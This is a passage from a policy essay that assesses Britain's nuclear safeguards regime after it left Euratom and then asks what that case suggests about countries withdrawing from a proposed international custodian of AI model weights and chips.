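On the objective of matching Euratom, 55% of respondents called the Regulations "moderately successful" and 33% "very successful". DESNZ gave no number of respondents, but all its percentages fit nine people or organisations, with fractions rounded down. On that assumption, the published answers were:

| Objective | Very successful | Moderately successful | Slightly successful | Answer not published |
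|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Euratom's coverage and effectiveness | 3 | 5 | – | 1 |
| Keep the confidence of the public, industry and trading partners | 6 | – | – | 3 |
| Follow good practice in British regulation | 4 | – | 3 | 2 |

With so few respondents, one changed answer would move a result by 11 percentage points. Every respondent was also either a regulated company or the regulator. The operators' opinions are still useful because they had worked under both regimes and knew how often inspectors came and how closely the inspectors read the accounts. But an honest operator could not tell from this whether the inspectors would have caught cheating.

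It is also unclear what "moderately successful" means for a standard of equivalence. Most respondents seem to have thought something was missing, but DESNZ did not report what. It assessed trading partners' confidence in Britain by asking British operators and the British regulator rather than the partners themselves.

DESNZ had better evidence that Britain was meeting its international obligations, because the IAEA had continued to reach safeguards conclusions for the country. For a nuclear-weapon state, though, those conclusions cover only material at the facilities the IAEA has selected, so they can't show whether the whole British regime matches Euratom's.

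The operators mostly complained that ONR demanded too much. They found accountancy and control plans expensive to write and maintain, questioned why ONR gave them so much weight, and thought the plans had grown beyond what they had been told to expect. Some also thought ONR regulated the plans disproportionately and inconsistently, which largely explains the three low marks for good practice. An earlier review of ONR had raised similar concerns. ONR acknowledged that newer inspectors sometimes used its guidance as a checklist instead of applying its principles to the site in front of them.

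Inexperience probably made this worse. ONR (2022) reported that its safeguards team had grown from six people to 26. The plans were new to the operators as well, and DESNZ found that inspectors and operators had no common training.

ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2023* broadly accepted the government's findings but called for further changes to the Regulations, because ONR had found weaknesses across the industry in the upkeep of safeguards systems and in long-term staffing. Both ONR and the operators may be right, since a company could neglect its accounting system while spending too much time describing it.

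In 2022, experts from France's nuclear research commission, its radiation protection institute and the Euratom Technical Committee (a French government body, despite its name) reviewed the British system. By ONR's account, they found the legal framework "structured, comprehensive and coherent" and ONR's approach effective. They recommended that ONR obtain stronger rights to the source code of its accounting database, which a private company had written. ONR reached an agreement in principle to do so.

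This is better evidence than the questionnaire, since the reviewers came from a Euratom member state and had no obvious stake in praising Britain. But ONR's summary mentions no comparison with Euratom's results. The reviewers advised ONR to have the framework reviewed again after some years. ONR plans to do this through the government's next review of the Regulations, which may not involve anyone from outside.

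### Inspections since 2021

There is no published count of safeguards inspections for 2021. ONR reported that most were green, with a "small handful" of ambers. A separate summary, ONR's *Hundreds of safety, security and safeguarding inspections carried out* (2021), gives 180 inspections in 11 months, but this combines the safeguards and security teams. The annual reports give comparable figures from 2022, and ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* fills in the third row:

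| Year | ONR inspections | Green | Amber | IAEA inspections | Facilities designated by the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39 | 35 | 4 | 25 | 3 |
| 2023 | 32 | 29 | 1 | 26 | 4 |
| 2024 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 37 | 4 |
| 2025 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 31 | 4 |

The other two inspections in 2023 were unfinished when ONR reported, with provisional green ratings.

ONR's inspections have fallen by almost half in three years, while its formal assessments of operators' documents have risen from six to 11 a year. Some of the work has therefore moved from site visits to document review. ONR also checks every accounting report operators submit.

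The drop in inspections from Euratom's level is much larger. Euratom carried out about 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, 11 times as many as ONR did in 2025. Some of Euratom's were joint visits with the IAEA, so a fairer modern total includes the IAEA's inspections. That total is 51, less than a quarter of the 2014 figure.

Longer inspections probably didn't make up the difference. Euratom's 220 inspections took about 1,000 person-days, or 4.5 each. To match that total, ONR's 20 inspections would have needed 50 person-days each, or ten inspectors on site for a week. ONR doesn't publish person-days, but nothing in its reports suggests visits on that scale.

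Part of the fall in inspections would have happened anyway, because Sellafield, where Euratom's inspectors spent about 39 weeks a year, stopped reprocessing fuel in 2022. That left less to inspect there, though the plutonium already in store still needed checking. The end of reprocessing can't easily explain why ONR's own inspections kept falling through 2024 and 2025.

### What a count of inspections can show

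Fewer inspections don't necessarily mean a lower chance of detecting theft. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans of plutonium, and a thief has replaced the contents of four with harmless powder. Inspectors choose cans at random, and measuring any of the four would reveal the substitution.

| Inspections in a year | Cans measured each time | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% |
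| 10 | 20 | 55% |

Each of the ten small inspections has about a 92% chance of missing all four false cans, and the chance that all ten miss them is about 45%. The single large inspection is much more likely to find one, but it might come 11 months after the theft. Frequent visits mainly help inspectors find a loss sooner, and cameras and seals can partly serve the same purpose.

The IAEA installed new equipment at one of its designated facilities in Britain, and by 2023 ONR reported that the IAEA could inspect at random there, with significantly fewer visits. An operator that doesn't know when inspectors will come can't safely hide a loss between visits, so the IAEA's safeguards at that facility may well have improved even though it inspected less often.

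ONR hasn't described a comparable change in its own methods. Euratom's inspectors routinely used their own equipment at the large sites, and ONR's inspectors still don't expect to do so. Checking an operator's records and systems works well for finding honest mistakes but is less likely to catch forgery, because forged records will look correct until someone measures the material.

The British regime should be about as good as Euratom's at finding a laboratory that has mislabelled its samples, but it is probably worse at finding a company that has deliberately falsified its books. The difference should be smallest at the four facilities where the IAEA takes its own measurements.

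The green ratings don't answer this question either, because they show only whether operators complied with the rules that ONR checked. ONR has also changed its description of green, from broad compliance with few or no minor shortfalls in 2022 and 2023 to no formal action by ONR in 2024 and 2025. The two may be equivalent in practice, but under the later description an operator could have several shortfalls and still be rated green if the inspector dealt with them informally.

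The amber ratings are more informative. ONR has most often found weak procedures, unreliable systems and too few capable staff. In desk assessments between 2022 and 2025, it rated four of eight accountancy and control plans amber, including both of those it assessed in 2025. It gave the same rating to only eight of 115 completed on-site inspections. The sample of plans is small, and ONR may have picked ones it already had doubts about, but operators and inspectors evidently still disagree about what a good plan looks like.

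### Records that do not match

The mismatch between site records and the accounts that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sends the IAEA has lasted at least three years. In 2023 and 2024, ONR reported it only for the Capenhurst enrichment site. In 2025, ONR reported differences between the IAEA's accounts and records at "UK sites", without naming Capenhurst. The problem may have spread, or ONR may only have changed its wording.

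ONR blames the mismatches on the conversion between reporting formats, which is plausible. If a site groups ten cylinders of uranium into one batch and the IAEA's format lists them separately, the totals can agree even though no line in one set of accounts matches a line in the other. But an inspector who has grown used to harmless mismatches could overlook one that matters. Euratom used to prepare these accounts for the IAEA, and Britain has not yet got the job completely right since taking it over.

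The IAEA seems satisfied overall. ONR reported that, after the 2025 annual review, the IAEA indicated that Britain was effectively meeting its obligations. ONR's *IAEA visit for the annual review of safeguards implementation* (2023) went further, claiming that the review had found ONR's international reporting to be among the most comprehensive in the world. This praise covers only the reports ONR sends abroad, and the IAEA wasn't asked to compare ONR's inspections with Euratom's.

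Outsiders depend on ONR's annual safeguards reports for nearly all of these figures. In 2023 DESNZ recommended ending the legal duty to produce these reports, arguing that ONR's general corporate reports now cover safeguards. Ending it would save little work and could make a further fall in inspections much harder to notice.

### Can a state inspect itself?

The main objection to the new regime is that its inspectors work for a British public body, ONR, whereas Euratom's worked for the European Commission. If the British government secretly took civil plutonium for weapons, British officials would be responsible for detecting it. The UK government's own *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) called it a fundamental principle that verification is independent of the country concerned.

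The danger is real in principle, but Britain has little reason to divert its own civil plutonium to weapons. The government's 1998 *Strategic Defence Review* put its defence stock at 7.6 tonnes, nearly a thousand times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, and declared 0.3 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium surplus. The government would more likely be tempted to hide an embarrassing loss at Sellafield, which it owns.

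Britain's agreement with the IAEA was also never meant to rule out military use. Hansard (1983) records a minister telling Parliament that the agreement was "not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defence programmes. Euratom checked that material was used as declared, so it could have exposed a secret diversion, but it had no power over material that Britain had openly moved to defence use.

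### The right to withdraw material

Britain can still do this openly, because its new agreement with the IAEA keeps the right to withdraw material for national security reasons.

Britain once made fairly frequent use of the corresponding right in the old agreement to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. By July 1998, it had given 591 notices of withdrawal, according to Hansard (1998). Most concerned temporary withdrawals, or material such as depleted uranium for shielding and small samples for research. That month the government promised to stop withdrawing material for nuclear weapons, to limit future withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for weapons, and to publish the details. It later gave Parliament a study of past withdrawals, broken down by year, material and reason (Hansard, 2000).

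However, the promise is only a policy, and the UK still has the legal right to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. In a statement circulated by the IAEA, the government expressly kept that right but undertook to use it very little. Hansard's *Nuclear Materials Safeguards* shows that ministers refused in 2000 when an MP asked them to negotiate the removal of the withdrawal clause.

Leaving Euratom has not visibly changed how Britain uses the right. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2019* covers the last full year of British membership, and we can compare it with *Withdrawals for 2023*, *Withdrawals for 2024* and *Withdrawals for 2025*:

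| Year | Notices for depleted uranium | Depleted uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | 470 |
| 2023 | 29 | 472.5 |
| 2024 | 33 | 586 |
| 2025 | 26 | 408 |

The depleted uranium was in shielded containers that defence sites borrowed while they replaced old radioactive sources. Other withdrawals were tiny samples for analysis, which in 2025 totalled 5 grams of uranium and less than a milligram of material containing plutonium. ONR recorded no withdrawals of highly enriched uranium in 2019 and none of any enriched uranium in the other three years.

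The law now supports part of the policy. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* require an operator to give 14 days' notice and get ONR's written consent before withdrawing material from civil use, and require ONR to publish information on withdrawals. The duty to publish is a stronger commitment to openness than a ministerial promise, though ministers could amend the Regulations. The consent requirement is probably a better check on companies than on the government, because Parliament excluded defence activities from the regime.

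The published lists are good evidence that Britain has kept its promise about declared withdrawals. They would not reveal a secret one.

### Who else is watching?

One argument for the regime is that ONR is independent. The UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation Post Implementation Review 2022* describes it as an independent regulator, established under the Energy Act 2013. The work and pensions secretary oversees ONR, so the ministry that promotes nuclear power isn't in charge of the regulator. But ministers still have considerable power over it. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *s108 Report 2020-21*, the secretary of state approves the appointment of the chief executive and the chief nuclear inspector, as well as ONR's strategy and annual plan.

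ONR is therefore well placed to resist pressure from a company. But the objection is about pressure from a determined government, and ONR is less protected against that.

The IAEA's inspectors don't answer to British ministers, and they visit the facilities it has designated for inspection about 30 times a year. ONR must also give the IAEA a list of other eligible facilities and advance notice of any removal. The government could lawfully remove a plutonium store from the list, but the IAEA would know. However, the IAEA has designated facilities on only two sites, whereas Euratom's inspectors went to all the main ones. No foreign inspectorate now routinely checks the nuclear material at British power stations.

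The countries that supply Britain provide a third check. They and Euratom can compare Britain's reports with their own records of what they shipped. They could also restrict nuclear trade if they caught Britain cheating, which would cost it far more than a few kilograms of plutonium are worth. But Britain's reports pass through ONR before reaching them and cover only material under their agreements.

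Together, these checks make it unlikely that Britain could divert a large amount of plutonium from the designated stores without anyone abroad noticing. They are much weaker against the diversion of small amounts from other sites. Britain is now in much the same position as the United States, which regulates its own civil material and lets the IAEA choose facilities to inspect. Of the five recognised weapon states, only France still has a compulsory outside inspectorate, because it remains in Euratom.

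### The new plutonium store

The IAEA's access to Sellafield matters most, because it is the strongest answer to the objection and because Sellafield is about to move its plutonium. ONR reported that, by 2024, DESNZ and the IAEA had agreed to designate the Sellafield Product and Residue Store for inspection when the retreatment plant starts work. The store will hold the repacked cans. If the plant opens late, the cans will stay where the IAEA already inspects them, so a delay should not create a gap in inspection.

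Verifying the material as it moves between the stores is likely to be harder. Staff will open cans in the plant, after which an inspector can no longer confirm that nothing is missing just by checking an old seal. ONR's reports mention a designation for the store but not for the plant. If the IAEA doesn't inspect inside the plant, it will need to compare what leaves the old stores with what reaches the new one. Even small measurement errors will add up over more than 30,000 packages, so the IAEA will need good measurements at both ends.

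## What does the case suggest about leaving a shared custodian of AI?

No shared custodian of AI exists yet. Researchers have proposed several, but they have thought much harder about how countries would join one than about how they would leave. Euratom is a useful precedent because it held legal title to dangerous material on behalf of its members, and one of them left in an orderly way.

### What an AI custodian would hold

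A custodian could hold any of the following:

- Model weights, the numbers that training produces. They contain everything the system has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.
- Large clusters of AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run these systems.
- The sole right to train the most capable systems, which everyone else would have to give up.

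Companies keep their own weights, and governments are still discussing whether to have common rules. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. He wanted the framework by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

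Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US Treasury secretary expected it to cover testing methods and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country would hand over weights or chips. International plans to control computing power are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

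### Three proposals and their exit terms

The most detailed exit terms are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI because it could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Some models had already passed that level by 2025. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

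They would still own the chips, but the coalition would control how the chips were used. That would be almost the reverse of the arrangement with Euratom, which owned the plutonium but left its use to the holder.

Under Article XV of the draft, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that time, it would have to move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control, or disable them permanently. Afterwards, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions" against it, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one of the treaty's alternatives to armed conflict.

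These terms would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Those two would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which must agree by consensus before anyone inspects a suspected site. A country that gives notice of withdrawal remains a party for another 12 months, so China could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres during that time. In the version of the treaty written for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XV has only the treaty's own agency supervise the exit. The 2025 draft also gives Council members a role, which would help if a small country left but not if the United States or China did.

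*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes a different plan, in which nine founding countries, including Britain, would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The project would own the AI systems it built, encrypt their weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

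With nine founders, six would have to combine their parts to unlock the weights. If Britain left with its part, the other eight could still unlock them, and Britain could not do so alone. The scheme protects the project less well against a split. If four founders left together with their parts, the remaining five would be locked out of their own models.

But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the models, and half of its computing power would be in the United States. Forethought worries that the Americans might seize the data centres once AGI existed, so it would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that could disable the centres. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Forethought published the plan as work in progress, so this is probably an omission rather than a decision to forbid withdrawal.

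*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one highly secure institution the sole right to train advanced AI. Members would ban such training everywhere else and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The proposal has no terms for a country's withdrawal, but it would require scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and promise not to work on similar projects after they left. If their own country withdrew, its government would have little reason to hold them to that promise.

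The proposal compares MAGIC to ITER, a fusion project too costly and complex for any one country to copy. When Britain lost its place in ITER, it couldn't take any of the machine with it, but its physicists kept what they had learned. Scientists from a country that left MAGIC would also keep their knowledge, and in AI that might be much of what the country needed to build a rival.

Other researchers want an inspectorate instead of a custodian. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining an agency modelled on the IAEA with a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that left such an inspectorate would presumably keep its models and chips, as Britain kept its plutonium.

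### Plutonium, weights and chips

Britain's exit was easier because inspectors could count the plutonium and it stayed where it was. ONR's method of accounting for it would not work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original intact, whereas stealing 2 kg of plutonium leaves 2 kg less in the store. Suppose a data centre has one copy of a model at the start of the year, receives none and sends none out. The ledger lists one copy and an inspector finds one, so the accounts balance even if an employee has made a second copy and hidden it.

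The copy would also be easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. There is also no safe amount to lose, because a single copy of the weights contains the whole system, whereas 2 kg of plutonium is too little for a bomb by the IAEA's measure.

A departing country could hand back its copy and swear that it had kept no others, but nobody could verify this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It finds that AI capabilities have no equivalent of what the IAEA can verify, and warns that an "IAEA for AI" might copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

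Chips are a better fit because they are physical, expensive and specialised, and a country can't copy them digitally. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so a data centre with 10,000 of them needs 7 megawatts for the chips alone. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect sites of that size from their buildings, substations and waste heat. The treaty's limit of 16 chips would need only about 11 kilowatts, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Inspectors could probably find a departing country's main sites but might miss small hoards.

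Controlling chips also limits the harm from copied weights, since a country needs chips to use them. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls are weaker against a country that already has the weights than against one that would have to train its own model.

### What could happen in 45 months?

Britain was subject to Euratom's rules for 45 months after Theresa May gave notice. AI could change a great deal in that time. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, put it at roughly four months.

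If each rate held steady, task length would grow as follows:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17 times | 44,000 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 8 times | 2,400 times |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 4 times | 130 times |

On Anthropic's figure, if AI systems could do one-hour tasks when a country gave notice, by the time it left they could do tasks of about 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

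These figures are not forecasts. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Task length also does not directly measure danger. Most importantly, the trend was measured while companies competed freely. A working custodian would have slowed it, so the table shows what might happen if one country's exit started a general race.

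Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 62 over 45 months. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 chips when a country gave notice, 16 chips could train it in the same time 45 months later. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 chips unmonitored. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, doesn't shrink every year.

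The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, the number of chips needed would fall more slowly, but a country that left the treaty could resume the research.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the slow pace of diplomacy as a problem for any AI body modelled on the IAEA. Britain's experience supports this, since ONR could not have matched Euratom's standard within the original two years.

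### The other conditions

The IAEA's inspectors stayed in Britain when Euratom's left, but AI has no second inspectorate. MIRI's draft would partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run checks using satellites and other intelligence. Both could keep checking a third country after it left, although they would lose access to its data centres. If China left, only the United States would still be checking it from outside.

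Britain had a strong reason to keep its safeguards credible because its trading partners could have refused to supply its nuclear industry. AI chips seem to offer similar leverage because a few countries dominate the supply chain. Forethought proposes cutting off all AI-related trade with countries that train large models without permission.

But a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip can run for years without help from its manufacturer. A country that stockpiled chips before giving notice would feel the loss of supply only gradually. Chips would be more like fuel if manufacturers built in locks that require regular approval from several countries, an option Scher and colleagues mention. The other countries could then stop a leaver's chips by withholding approval. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that hardware-enabled enforcement isn't yet good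 enough for governance.

Britain also had a nuclear regulator, ONR, that already knew the sites. Under MIRI's draft, each member would need a domestic agency to enforce the research ban, so a departing country would already have one. Its usefulness would depend on the government it answered to. ONR succeeded because ministers wanted it to do much the same job as Euratom.

An AI custodian could rely least on this last condition. Britain left Euratom because of Brexit and did not object to the inspections, but a country that leaves a treaty banning the most powerful AI may well be leaving in order to build it.

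A founder could also leave for friendlier reasons. In Forethought's project, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could win most decisions alone. Another founder might leave because it objected to being outvoted, just as Britain objected to the European Court of Justice, and still want to keep the safety rules. The British case is a reasonable guide to such an exit.

### North Korea's exit

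North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it wanted nuclear weapons. The treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. It had expelled the IAEA's inspectors shortly before the announcement. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its exit, which is coincidentally how long Britain took to replace Euratom.

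North Korea's material could be counted too. The IAEA had monitored the used fuel from the Yongbyon reactor for years, so other governments had a good idea of how much plutonium North Korea could extract. They were warned of the danger, but this didn't stop North Korea from extracting the plutonium. The country had little foreign nuclear trade to lose, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions weren't enough to stop its weapons programme.

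Two exits are too few to show which conditions matter most. But they suggest that good accounting can't make an exit safe if the country leaving wants what the rules forbid and can bear the consequences of getting it.

Britain is also a poor test because already having nuclear weapons made its exit safer. With AI, a country that already leads the field could probably do the most harm by leaving. It would have the researchers, the chips and perhaps copies of the best models' weights, and it could start improving those models at once.

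### How should countries be able to leave?

The first choice is how much notice a departing member must give. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, while the Outer Space Treaty and MIRI's draft require a year. Long notice gives everyone time to move chips and build replacement institutions, and Britain needed all the time it had. But it also gives a hostile country time to copy weights and hide chips while it still has a member's access.

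A better rule might tie the exit to a result instead of a date. The House of Lords tried something similar when it voted to delay withdrawal from Euratom until replacement agreements were ready. An AI treaty could suspend a country's access to shared weights on the day it gave notice and release it from its duties only once inspectors had accounted for its chips. But the remaining members would then have an incentive to drag out the inspection, so the treaty would also need a deadline and an independent arbitrator.

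Members must also decide who keeps what when a country leaves. Britain kept the plutonium on its territory, with Euratom retaining some rights over material that belonged to EU owners. MIRI's draft would take away a departing country's large clusters and chip factories. That is much safer for everyone else, but it could deter countries from joining, since few would risk their most valuable industry on a treaty they might later regret. Compensation might help, though Scher and colleagues' exit terms don't include any.

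A treaty could also impose duties that continue after a country leaves. Britain promised to keep its safeguards equivalent to Euratom's, and its trade agreements attach conditions to nuclear material that can outlast the agreements themselves. The case for such duties is stronger for AI because a former member could endanger everyone, but they would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 test as a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter on a country that was still a UN member, so they are a weak precedent for letting former treaty partners bomb a data centre on their own authority.

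The case supports putting the most important duties in more than one treaty. Britain still had to report to the IAEA and accept its inspections after leaving Euratom because it had a separate agreement with the IAEA. Similarly, a country that left a shared custodian of AI would find it harder to escape inspections if it had also promised another body, or its chip suppliers, to accept them.

The hardest question is whether countries should be able to leave at all. Scher and colleagues fear that one exit could set off a race to superintelligence, which is a good reason to make leaving very difficult. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would deter exit, but either country could also use them during an unrelated crisis, and a hacker might be able to trigger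 them. The switches would not prevent anyone from using weights already copied to somewhere without them.

The case for allowing exit is that sovereign states rarely join something they can never leave, and a state that badly wants to leave but can't may break the rules in secret. If it can leave legally, the other members at least get a warning. The right to leave also protects members from the custodian itself. Forethought worries that an international AGI project could concentrate too much power, and a country that couldn't leave would have little defence if that happened.

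Intelsat's founders made leaving less attractive, without forbidding it, by starting with temporary agreements. These agreements, made in 1964, gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes in return for its promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40 per cent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The AGI project that Forethought proposes would also start with an interim treaty, which members would have to replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The prospect of new terms would give an unhappy member a reason to stay and bargain.

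Intelsat's members also won the right to set up separate regional satellite systems without leaving. That was harmless with satellites, but an AI custodian couldn't make the same concession, because its purpose would be to prevent a second AGI project.
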